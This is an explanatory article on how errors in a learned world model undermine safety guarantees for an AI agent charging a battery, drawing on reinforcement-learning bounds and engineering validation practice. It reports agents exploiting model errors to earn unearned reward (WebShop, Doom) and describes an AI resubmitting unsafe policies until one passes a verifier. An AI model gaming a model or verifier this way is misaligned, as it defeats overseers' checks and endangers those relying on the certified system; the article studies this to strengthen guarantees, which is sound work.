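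Spork and colleagues restate a theorem that gives a better bound for tasks that end. The error is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled, provided the model correctly specifies which states settle it. If charging sessions last 90 one-minute steps on average and ε is 10⁻⁴, the error is at most 0.9% per session, even if a few sessions last all night.

### Why the error in a total grows faster

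Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. When such an agent plans with a model, its designer needs to know how much a policy's reward in the model can differ from its reward in reality. The classic answer is the simulation lemma from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

Their condition is on single entries in the model. A model is an α-approximation if every transition probability and every state's average reward are within α of their true values. The lemma says that a policy's return over T steps in the model is then within e of its true return if

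α = O((e / (N · T · G))²),

where N is the number of states, G is the largest possible return over T steps, and O means "up to a constant factor". The main constraint in the proof is 3√α · N · T · G ≤ e/4, which makes α at most (e / (12 · N · T · G))².

For a small battery model with 10,000 states, a return between 0 and 1, and an e of one in a thousand over a day, this condition would require every transition probability to be right to within 3 × 10⁻²³. The coupling bound gives the same accuracy with an ε of 7 × 10⁻⁷. Kearns and Singh didn't need a sharper condition. They wanted to prove that the experience an agent needs grows only polynomially (like some fixed power of T and N) rather than exponentially, and a larger constant or exponent than necessary doesn't affect that result.

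Later authors replaced the entry-by-entry condition with one on the whole distribution over next states. Lobel and Parr give this version for a fixed number of steps, H, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the model has the rewards right and ε is again the total variation distance, the expected total reward is off by at most

ε · H(H − 1)/2.

This bound grows with the square of H, whereas the bound for a violation grows in proportion to n, because errors in reward add up over the run but a violation counts only once, however long the cell stays hot. The reward t steps into the run can be wrong only if the model and reality have already diverged, which has probability at most tε. Summing this for t from 0 to H − 1 gives the formula.

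Suppose the operator wants to predict how many minutes per day a cell spends above 45 °C. With ε at 10⁻⁴, the prediction can be off by 104 minutes on average. The probability that the model diverges from the battery during the day is only about 13%, but when it does, this happens about halfway through on average, and every prediction for the remaining 720 minutes or so may be wrong.

The square appears because a total over H steps can be as large as H, not because a model becomes inaccurate faster when it predicts rewards. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the lemma for a total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, in which case the error is at most the total variation distance between the distributions over whole runs. By the coupling argument, that distance is at most nε.

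Many researchers use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed end. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so only about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter much. The usual bound on the error is then γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 999, while the largest possible total reward is 1,000. Lobel and Parr attribute this to the standard proof, which adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even when hardly any probability is still correctly placed. Their overlap method lowers the bound to about 500.

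They also prove that no one can derive a tighter bound from the same information. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever in one environment, while in the other the agent has probability ε at each step of slipping from it into a state that gives no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how people train models, since a cleverer analysis of the same model won't help. A designer who knows more than the worst-case ε can get a tighter bound. For example, the version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model.

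Designers of learning agents often avoid the problem by having the agents plan only a few steps ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the squared horizon as the reason some algorithms simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model. This is reasonable for an agent that can learn from its mistakes, but a verifier for the battery has to check more than ten minutes ahead, because a charging plan that is safe for ten minutes may overheat a cell within the hour.

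### Errors of a fraction of a degree

So far, the battery's temperatures have been whole degrees. Suppose instead that the model predicts exactly 41.300 °C and the cell reaches exactly 41.301 °C. The prediction is off by only 0.001 °C, but the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, because the model gives probability 1 to a temperature that never occurs. The coupling bound is then useless from the first minute.

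Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this happens whenever two distributions have no outcome in common, however close together the outcomes are. They instead measure error with the Wasserstein metric, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In this case, that distance is 0.001 °C.

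With an error in degrees, one has to ask what happens to it next. Let η be the new error that the model adds each minute, and let L be the factor by which a minute can multiply a temperature difference that is already there. After one minute the error is at most η. After two it is at most Lη + η, the old error multiplied by L plus the new one. After n minutes it is at most

η(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = η(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

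or simply nη if L is exactly 1. Asadi and colleagues prove this for the Wasserstein metric, and show that the bound is exact for some models whose equations are linear and involve no chance. The table gives the bound for an η of 0.001 °C.

| Growth factor per minute, L | After 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 1 day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.05 °C | 0.09 °C | just under 0.1 °C |
| 1 | 0.06 °C | 0.24 °C | 1.44 °C |
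| 1.01 | 0.08 °C | 0.99 °C | about 167,000 °C |

With L at 0.99, a cell that is warmer than predicted loses its extra heat to the air, and old errors fade. With L at 1.01, a warmer cell produces more extra heat than the air can carry away, so errors compound. The figure of 167,000 °C after a day is an error bound, not a forecast. It is too large to be useful, although the same model was accurate to within a degree for the first four hours.

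The two systems differ by only 2% in L, and their models have the same one-minute error. A modeller who reports only that error therefore leaves out L, which the operator also needs to know.

L has to cover every state the argument allows, so a small unstable region can make the bound too loose to be useful for the whole battery. A lithium-ion cell, for example, cools by itself at moderate temperatures but can keep heating itself once it is very hot. An engineer may be able to avoid this problem by using the value of L for moderate temperatures and proving that neither the model nor the battery leaves that range. Asadi and colleagues also allow L to be the smaller of the model's growth factor and the real system's.

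A bound on the model's error in degrees can serve as a safety margin in the guarantee. If the real temperature is never more than 0.1 °C above the predicted one, the verifier can show that the battery stays below 45 °C by proving that the predicted temperature stays below 44.9 °C. With L at 1.01, the margin needed for a full day would be thousands of times the 45 °C limit.

This works only if η bounds the error in every minute of every run. The Wasserstein metric gives an average, and an average error of 0.1 °C is compatible with a one-in-ten chance of being off by a degree. An average may be good enough to predict electricity bills, but it can't support a guarantee that the chance of failure is at most one in a million.

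L also depends on the policy. Asadi and colleagues compare the model with reality for a fixed sequence of actions, but the battery's agent reacts to the temperature, so an error in the temperature also changes what the agent does. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) accounts for this with a growth factor of L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f is how sensitive the equipment is to its state and the action, and L_π is how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the state. With L_f at 0.99, even a mild L_π of 0.02 raises the factor to 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01.

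An agent that speeds up the fans when a cell is warm will shrink the error. The formula does not account for this, because it uses only the size of the reaction, not its direction. An engineer who analyses the battery and the policy together as one system may find that L is below 1 after all. A policy that jumps from full power to none at 41 °C is harder to deal with, because near that threshold a temperature error of a thousandth of a degree can change the action completely.

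### When a one-in-a-million guarantee survives

An error of 10⁻⁴ is small next to a probability of 0.7 but huge next to one in a million, so for rare events error is better measured as a ratio. Suppose each real transition probability is at most 1.001 times the one in the model. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so a run of 1,440 one-minute steps is at most 1.001^1440, or about 4.2, times as likely as in the model. The probability of a violation is the sum over all the runs that contain one, so it can grow by at most the same factor, for example from one in a million to about four in a million.

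The additive bound can be useless for the same battery. If each probability may be up to 0.1% higher than in the model, the total variation distance may be almost 0.001 per minute, and the bound δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^n is then about 76%. Both bounds are correct, but the ratio bound is much tighter because it uses the fact that anything very unlikely in the model is also very unlikely in reality.

Larger errors can make the guarantee worthless, however. An error factor of 1.01 per minute compounds to 1.7 million over the day, which raises a risk bound of one in a million above 100%. To keep the risk from growing more than tenfold, the factor has to stay below about 1.0016. These figures assume the worst case, in which the model underestimates the probability of every step on the way to a violation. If it underestimates only the few dangerous steps, the factor applies only to those. With at most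 20 such steps in any violating run, even a factor of 1.1 at each raises the risk less than sevenfold.

Kearns and Singh use ratios in the proof of their lemma. If a transition has a probability above some threshold β, an additive error of α changes it by a factor of at most 1 + α/β, and T such steps change the probability of a run by a factor of at most (1 + α/β)^T. They treat transitions below the threshold separately, because a small additive error can multiply a tiny probability many times over. They show that a run of T steps includes one of these with probability at most βNT, and allow for the reward that such runs could contribute. This allowance adds little error to an estimate of average reward. The battery's violations, though, may happen only in runs that include a very unlikely step, and the ratio bound doesn't cover those runs.

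The ratio bound fails completely if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen, since no factor turns zero into a positive number. This can happen even when the additive error is small. Spork and colleagues note that a slightly altered model may contain transitions that are impossible in the original. The fan failures are an example.

One can combine the two kinds of bound. Let u be the largest probability, in any one minute, that the battery does something the model treats as impossible, and let r be the largest ratio for everything else. Runs that include an "impossible" step have a total probability of at most nu, and the ratio argument covers the rest, so

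real violation probability ≤ nu + rⁿδ.

If r is 1.001 and the fans are the only omission, this comes to 274 + 4, or 278 in a million per day. The fans account for the 274, which neither a stronger proof nor more accurate values for the cells would reduce.

Adding fan failures to the model would help a great deal, even if the modeller knew only roughly how often they happen. If the model used half the true failure rate, it would still put the risk from fans at about 14 in a million per day. The certificate for one in a million would then fail its check, and the operator would learn of the problem before switching the agent on.

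## Why an agent's chosen actions tend to fall where the model is wrong

The ε in these bounds has to cover every state and action, but a modeller usually has only an average error over some set of measurements. That average can be accurate overall and still be a poor guide to the model's error on the policy the operator ends up using. A person or an algorithm chose that policy because it did well in the model, which can happen either because the policy is good or because the model is wrong about it.

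### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an engineer uses the world model to compare 1,000 charging policies for a hot day. Each policy would actually heat the hottest cell to 45.5 °C, which is over the limit. The model's forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The engineer picks the policy with the lowest forecast. On average, the lowest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 standard deviations, or 1.6 °C, below zero, so the chosen policy's forecast is about 43.9 °C, roughly a degree under the limit.

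Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Even if every estimate is unbiased on its own, the estimate for the option that wins the comparison is too favourable on average. The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates:

| Equally good policies compared | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | In the battery example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 °C |
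| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 °C |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 °C |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 °C |

These figures are for a bad case. Two policies that differ by one minute of charging share nearly all of their error, so a thousand near-copies give the engineer far fewer than a thousand chances to be fooled. The expected disappointment also shrinks as the policies' true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to the paper's simulations.

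The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected before the analysis. If the policies' true peaks vary as much as the model's errors do, each forecast should move halfway back to the average. This requires knowing how large the errors are, which is itself in doubt.

A verifier doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because it judges the policy with the same model. It can make the problem worse if an AI keeps submitting policies until one passes. Suppose the model's errors give each unsafe policy an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, with a certificate that contains no errors in its proof. An AI that submits 1,000 unsafe policies then gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

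### Data from one policy, predictions about another

So far we have treated the model's errors as random. Real models tend to be least accurate where data are scarce, and a new policy may spend much of its time in those situations.

Suppose the battery's model is built from two years of logs, recorded under a cautious policy that almost never charged at full power once a cell had passed 40 °C. The modeller tests the model on held-out logs and finds an average error of one in a million per minute. The new policy charges at full power at 41 °C whenever electricity is cheap. Few logged minutes combine that power and temperature, so the model could be badly wrong about them without much effect on the average. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap. The model is reliable only for the combinations of situation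 and action that the data-collecting policy tried, but the policy under test takes actions outside that set.

There is a standard bound for this. Let β(s, a) be the fraction of logged minutes in which the battery was in state s and the old policy took action a. Let d(s, a) be the same fraction for the new policy on the real battery, and let e(s, a) be the model's total variation distance from reality for that state and action. Then

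Σ d(s, a) · e(s, a) = Σ [d(s, a) / β(s, a)] · β(s, a) · e(s, a) ≤ C · Σ β(s, a) · e(s, a),

where C is the largest value of d(s, a)/β(s, a). In words, the average error that the new policy meets is at most C times the average error in the logs. Researchers call C the concentrability coefficient, and *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it to measure the mismatch between the data and the best policy. The coupling argument works with averages too, so if ε̄ is the average error in the logs,

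real violation probability ≤ δ + n · C · ε̄.

With an ε̄ of one in a million and a C of 1, model error adds at most 0.14% per day. But if full-power charging at 41 °C takes up one in 100,000 of the logged minutes and 5% of the new policy's, C is at least 5,000. The bound on the added risk is then at least 7.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

C is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action in a state where the old one never took it. Even a small average error over the logs then puts no limit on the model's error under the new policy. The model may still be accurate there. If its equations for heat are right, they may hold at power levels nobody has tried. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) therefore uses a less pessimistic coefficient, which compares the model's error under the new policy directly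 with its error under the data and is never larger than the ratio of visits. But calculating this coefficient requires knowing the model's error where there are no data.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that keeping the ratio bounded for all policies requires data on every combination of state and action. A designer who wanted logs that suit any policy would therefore need data on charging the battery at full power at 44.9 °C.

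Ordinary held-out tests don't reveal the gap, because the held-out data also come from the old policy. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports an experiment with learned reward scorers, which judge outcomes instead of predicting them. A scorer for a drawer task was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. A poor test result was also misleading for another scorer, whose correlation with the truth was 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

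### Model exploitation

An agent that learns or plans inside a model can find actions that score well only because the model is wrong, which is called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable if the agent can adjust its policy smoothly. At any policy, either some small adjustment raises the score in the model and lowers it in reality, or the two scores always improve together. If they improve together everywhere, the model and reality rank all policies identically. Therefore, apart from trivial cases, any model that does not reproduce the real ranking exactly is exploitable. The theorem doesn't imply that the mistakes are large or that a given agent will find them.

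Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, observed this in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a product that meets every stated requirement. Their world model was a language model that predicted the next web page and whether the purchase would count as a success. They trained one agent in this fixed model and another in WebShop itself. After 120 updates, the agent trained in the model succeeded in 51.5% of test tasks in WebShop, compared with 65.0% for the agent trained there.

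To find the model's mistakes, the researchers took the agent at several stages of training, let it make 1,024 attempts in the model, and replayed the same actions in the store.

| Updates in the world model | Failures the model counted as successes | Successes the model counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 37 | 8 |
| 60 | 118 | 11 |
| 75 | 131 | 12 |

The model did not change during training, so the increase comes from the agent's behaviour. Almost all of the growth was in errors that earned the agent a reward, whereas we might expect both kinds of error to grow substantially if the agent had merely reached unfamiliar situations. A better agent also completes more purchases, which creates more chances for false successes, but this probably explains only part of the rise. Between updates 30 and 60, false successes more than tripled, while the agent's real success rate on a separate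 set of tasks grew by a factor of 1.6.

Despite the exploitation, the agent's real success rate reached 56.5% after 150 updates. When Mao and colleagues corrected only the false successes in the rewards, the rate was 60.5%, compared with 52.5% when they corrected only the false failures. Correcting both gave 55.0%, less than correcting false successes alone, which suggests that single training runs are too noisy for small differences to mean much.

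A world model can overestimate how well a policy will do outside the model's training data, even if nobody optimised the policy against the model. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested a fixed policy for a robot arm that puts a bowl on a plate, with a physics simulator standing in for reality. When the bowl's position was within the range of the training data, the policy succeeded in 17 of 25 trials (68%), and the world model's estimate was 60%. When the bowl was outside that range, the policy failed all 25 trials, but the estimate was still 36%. An improved world model estimated 4%. On a second task, the shift did less harm, and the original model overestimated the policy's success both inside and outside the range.

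The best-known early case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). An agent learned to dodge fireballs in a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, where the score is the number of time steps it survives. With randomness in the network set very low, the agent scored 2,086 in the model but only 193 in the real game, below the 210 scored by an agent that moved at random. The monsters in that version of the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the model omitted an event, as with the battery's fan failures. In other runs the agent found an exploit, a way of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. More randomness made such exploits harder to find, and at the best setting the agent scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game.

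Not every agent exploits its model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a jointed-pendulum swing-up task, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. A flawed model can still be useful for training. On four real-robot tasks, Liu and colleagues' policy succeeded in 31% of trials before any training in a world model, 39% after training in the original model and 51% after training in the improved one.

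A common fix is to collect new data with the new policy. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,500 attempts by a robot policy, trained the policy in a model built from them, and then refined the model with 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. This narrows the gap, but further training changes the policy again, so the deployed version may differ from every version used to collect data.

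### When other people respond to the agent

The ratio C compares two policies in the same environment, but sometimes a policy changes the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions the economic version of this problem, known as the Lucas critique after Robert Lucas's 1976 paper. The critique is that a rule based on an estimated model of the economy can fail because people adapt to the rule.

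Suppose electricity is rarely cheap on hot afternoons in the battery's logs. The new agent charges at full power whenever the price falls below a certain level. The owners of nearby solar farms notice that they now have a reliable buyer at that price, so they build more panels, and electricity starts to become cheap on hot afternoons. The old price model may have described the earlier market perfectly, but logs from before the agent's deployment could not have included this change, because the agent caused it.

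The operator can protect the guarantee by using a model that allows any sequence of prices. The certificate then has to show that the policy keeps the cells cool under every such sequence, which is feasible because the agent can refuse to charge a warm battery. Such a proof is harder when safety depends on what other people do, as with a car in rush-hour traffic.

### Bounds that hold for every policy

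The original coupling bound avoids the problem of selection. If ε is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, it doesn't matter how many policies the AI tried or why it chose this one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also uses such a worst-case ε to limit exploitation. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and about H steps matter, one policy can't score more than roughly H²ε above another in the model and also more than roughly H²ε below it in reality. With one step per minute for a day (H = 1,440) and an ε of one in a million, that limit is about 2 points out of a possible 1,440.

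Such an ε is much harder to obtain than an average. A small battery model with 10,000 states and ten power settings has 100,000 combinations to check, and a large error in any one invalidates the bound. The operator's guarantee needed an ε of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Confirming that by observation would take about 8,000 years per combination. Measurements alone can't supply the bound, so it has to rest partly on knowledge that covers many combinations at once, such as the law that relates current to heat.

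Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, need the worst-case error only within a region where the model is trustworthy, and they cut off simulated runs that leave it. Since the true error is unknown, they estimate it from the disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same data. Disagreement is a sensible warning sign for unfamiliar temperatures, but if the logs contain no fan failures, the networks may all predict that fans never fail.

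### Real trials of the chosen policy

The engineer can also test the chosen policy on the real battery. The optimizer's curse comes from choosing and judging a policy with the same flawed model. If the engineer fixes the policy first and then runs new trials under the conditions of use, the model's errors don't affect the results, so the observed failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the real one.

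The reply holds only if the trials are not themselves used to select a policy. Suppose an engineer gives each of 20 robot policies 50 trials and reports the best result. If every policy succeeds half the time, the best will score about 63% on average. Retraining a policy after each failed test and repeating the test until it passes inflates the result in the same way, but more slowly. Mao and colleagues guarded against this by reserving 500 tasks for a single comparison, fixed in advance, between two ways of choosing which simulated results to check. The success rates were 66.4% and 64.4%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so even 500 fresh tasks were not enough to show which was better.

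So an unbiased estimate can be far too imprecise, and confirming the operator's limit of one in a million would take thousands of years of trials. The trials also can't include other people's responses that take years, such as building solar farms.

Trials are more informative if the engineer records temperatures as well as violations. If a cell reaches 44.8 °C when the model predicted 42 °C, the day counts as a success, but the gap is strong evidence that the model is wrong about conditions the chosen policy leads to.

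## How computational scientists measure a model's error

A prediction can differ from a measurement because the model's physics is wrong, the simulation program solved its equations badly, someone entered the wrong air temperature, or the probe reads high. Computational scientists have methods for separating these causes. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, gives the usual order of work. The engineer builds a model for a particular use, checks its numerical errors, collects measurements, and estimates the uncertainty in both the predictions and the measurements. The engineer then compares the two to estimate the model's error.

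### Checking the program and its arithmetic

Code verification tests the program on problems with known exact answers. For the battery's heat-flow program, one such problem is a uniform slab that starts hot and cools from its surfaces. The program divides the slab into small blocks and computes one temperature for each, so its answers are slightly off. The error should be roughly proportional to h^p, where h is the block size and p is the order of the numerical method. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* gives an order of 1 for a common way of simulating thin shells, and 2 for a certain fluid solver as long as the flow contains no shock waves. If halving the block size only halves a second-order program's error, instead of cutting it to a quarter, the program probably has a bug, even if its answers look plausible.

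Solution verification estimates the numerical error in problems without a known answer, such as the battery itself. The standard method is Richardson extrapolation, which compares results for different block sizes. Suppose the second-order program gives these peak temperatures for a test schedule:

| Block size | Predicted peak | Change from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 mm | 36.5 °C | |
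| 2 mm | 40.1 °C | 3.6 °C |
| 1 mm | 41.0 °C | 0.9 °C |

The second change is a quarter of the first, as it should be for a second-order method. Halving the blocks removes three quarters of the error, so the last change of 0.9 °C is three times the error that remains, which is therefore about 0.3 °C. In general, if f(h) is the result for block size h, the exact solution of the equations is approximately

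f(h) + (f(h) − f(2h)) / (2^p − 1),

which here is 41.0 + 0.9/3 = 41.3 °C. The modeller could adopt 41.3 °C as the prediction. But the extrapolation assumes that the errors follow the formula closely, so our modeller keeps 41.0 °C and counts the 0.3 °C as numerical uncertainty. Smaller blocks would reduce it further, until rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic build up and outweigh the gain.

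Babuška and Oden argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006) that engineers can do both kinds of numerical verification with high confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. This makes sense because numerical verification, unlike validation, needs no measurements of the real battery.

### Carrying uncertain inputs through to the result

The program also needs inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as the cells' electrical resistance and the temperature of the air around them. In uncertainty quantification, the modeller gives each input a probability distribution, runs the model many times with values drawn from these distributions, and measures how much the predictions vary. When the uncertainties are small, it may be enough to change one input at a time. Suppose a typical error in the resistance moves the predicted peak by 0.7 °C and a typical error in the air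 temperature moves it by 0.4 °C. If the two errors are independent, they sometimes offset each other, so their typical combined effect is √(0.7² + 0.4²), or about 0.8 °C.

That independence can matter a lot. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), a chapter of its report on complex models, gives the example of a system that fails if any of its 15 components fails. Each component's failure probability is between 0.002 and 0.007. If all 15 have the lowest value, the system's failure probability is 0.03, and if all have the highest, it is 0.10. If the 15 values are instead independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, the 95% interval is only about 0.055 to 0.076. (The Council prints 0.060 to 0.070, which is too narrow for these assumptions.) The narrower interval is more useful for planning, but a single bad batch of material could push all 15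 probabilities towards 0.007 together.

### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

To validate the model, the modeller puts temperature probes in the cells and runs the same schedule on the real battery. ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer, V&V 20, then calculates the comparison error

E = S − D,

where S is the simulation's result and D is the measured value. Each differs from the true temperature T. The simulation's result is T plus the errors due to the model's equations, its inputs and its numerical solution, and the measured value is T plus a measurement error. When we subtract one from the other, T cancels:

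E = δ_model + (δ_input + δ_num − δ_D).

Nobody knows the errors in the bracket, but the modeller has estimated how large each is likely to be. If they are independent, the standard uncertainty of the whole bracket is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

and the model error probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

In the battery test, the predicted peak is 41.0 °C and the measured peak is 43.0 °C, so E is −2.0 °C. The numerical, input and probe uncertainties are 0.3 °C, 0.8 °C and 0.5 °C, which gives a u_val of √0.98, or about 1.0 °C. The model therefore underestimates the peak by about 1 to 3 °C. If its error is similar under the agent's policy, a certified peak of 44 °C may be 45 to 47 °C, which is at or above the operator's limit.

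That range covers only about two thirds of the possible errors if they are normally distributed. A 95% range would be twice as wide, with the model reading between 0 and 4 °C too low. To leave only a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error, the operator would have to allow for 4.75 standard uncertainties, or a model that reads as much as 6.7 °C too low. This last figure is unreliable because it assumes that the normal distribution holds far out in its tails, which a handful of tests can't confirm. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) shows the errors of two simulations, one of a deformed steel plate and one of electrical voltages, and a normal curve fits neither well.

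V&V 20 estimates the model's error without judging whether the model meets any requirement, as Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*. This is sensible, because a test that passed the model whenever E was smaller than u_val would be easier to pass with worse measurements. With probes that are uncertain by 3 °C, u_val would be 3.1 °C, and the battery model would pass despite its gap of 2 °C. The National Research Council makes the same objection to statistical tests of whether a model's error is zero. Even an extremely biased model passes such a test if the data are poor enough, and a very useful model can fail when there is plenty of good data.

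### The validation domain

So far, the modeller has compared the model with one run of the battery. ASME calls each set of conditions where someone has made such a comparison a validation point, and together these points form the validation domain. Suppose the battery's tests cover air temperatures from 10 to 30 °C, power up to 60% of the maximum, and cells less than two years old. Predicting the battery's behaviour at 20 °C and 50% power is then interpolation, but predicting it at full power on a 38 °C afternoon, when the operator most needs the guarantee, is extrapolation.

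The boundary of the domain is often unclear. In an example from the National Research Council, experimenters drop a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 metres and use a model to predict how long a softball will take to fall 100 metres. A cautious reader would trust the model only for the three tested balls and the tested heights. A less cautious reader might include the softball, at least up to 60 metres, because its size and density lie between those of the other balls. But a softball has a different surface, which affects the drag, and the model doesn't include surface texture. The Council calls it an open question how to adjust the prediction and its uncertainty for such differences.

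Extrapolation is unnecessary when there are many measurements of the exact situation. The Council reports that in Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of daily maximum temperatures were within 6 °F (3.3 °C) of the National Weather Service's forecast. For a forecast that repeats the previous day's maximum, 90% were within 14 °F (7.8 °C). Anyone can calculate such figures without knowing how the forecasting model works, but they apply to tomorrow's forecast only if tomorrow is like the days in the record.

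A model's agreement with measurements inside the domain doesn't limit how large its error can be outside it. Suppose two models of the battery are identical, except that one includes a chemical reaction that starts to release heat at 42 °C. If no cell went above 40 °C during the tests, both models predict the same result for every test, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Above 42 °C, their predictions can differ by any amount, depending on how much heat the reaction releases.

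To bound the error outside the domain, the modeller has to add a premise, for example that the error changes by at most 0.1 °C for each degree of air temperature. Then if the error is at most 3 °C when the air is at 30 °C, it is at most 3.8 °C when the air is at 38 °C. The tests can't establish this premise, so it has to come from knowledge of how batteries work, such as evidence that no new source of heat appears between 30 °C and 38 °C. Interpolation also needs such a premise, because the tests cover only particular points, but the premise is much easier to defend over short distances between tests.

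The National Research Council warns that a model may lack a process that hardly mattered in the tests but matters a great deal in use. It finds no agreed mathematical framework for judging predictions that extrapolate. It also concludes that nobody can justify calling a model simply "validated". A proper statement gives the predicted quantity, the accuracy and the domain, for example that the model predicts peak cell temperature to within 3 °C when the air is between 10 and 30 °C, power is at most 60% and the cells are under two years old.

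### Calibration is not validation

Modellers usually close a gap like this one of 2 °C by calibration, which means adjusting uncertain parameters until the predictions match the measurements. If the air was at 25 °C, the model predicted a rise of 16 °C and the real rise was 18 °C. Raising the cells' resistance in the model by 12.5% produces 12.5% more heat, which brings the predicted rise to 18 °C. E is now zero because the modeller chose the resistance to make it zero, so this test is no longer evidence of the model's accuracy, and the modeller needs a new measurement to check it.

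A common precaution is to calibrate the model on half of the data and check it against the other half. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) write that in groundwater modelling the model usually fits the second half poorly. The modellers then adjust the parameters again, so the second half becomes part of the calibration. Oreskes and her colleagues call the resulting agreement "forced empirical adequacy".

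Calibration also assumes that some choice of parameters would make the model right. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, dropped that assumption and added a term for the error that remains even with the best parameters. In their approach, which they illustrated with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia, a measurement z is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here η is the model's prediction, x represents the conditions, such as power and air temperature, and θ the unknown parameters, such as resistance. The model discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between the model and reality under those conditions, and ε is the measurement error. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, and estimate it together with the parameters.

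Correcting for the discrepancy can improve predictions. In a study that the National Research Council describes, engineers drove a test vehicle seven times over a track with potholes and estimated how far off a computer model of its suspension was. They then used the correction to predict the loads on a new type of vehicle. When they drove that vehicle over the track, the corrected predictions were much closer to the measured loads than the uncorrected ones, though not perfect. However, the engineers had to assume that the discrepancy would be the same for both vehicles.

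### More data can make the wrong answer look certain

The trouble with the discrepancy term is that the data determine only the sum of η and δ. Whatever value the modeller picks for the resistance, there is some discrepancy curve that makes up the difference exactly. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, explains the consequences using an example from a paper he wrote with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir in 2014. A simple machine turns effort x into work. The model says that the work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan first fitted the model without a discrepancy term, to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4:

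| Measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Standard deviations below the true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

With more data, the estimate hardly changes, but its stated uncertainty shrinks around the wrong value. The fitted efficiency is too low because it compensates for the friction that the model leaves out. The best fit also depends on where the measurements are taken. With 91 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate drops to 0.528.

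Adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy makes the estimate of β much less certain, which is more realistic, but the estimate still misses the true value and doesn't improve with more data. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, well inside the range of the data, are good and improve with more data. At an effort of 6, outside that range, more data don't help. Real knowledge of the discrepancy does help, for example knowing that friction losses are zero when there is no effort and increase from there. O'Hagan concludes that better knowledge of this kind improves the chances of finding the right parameters, and that extrapolation requires even more of it.

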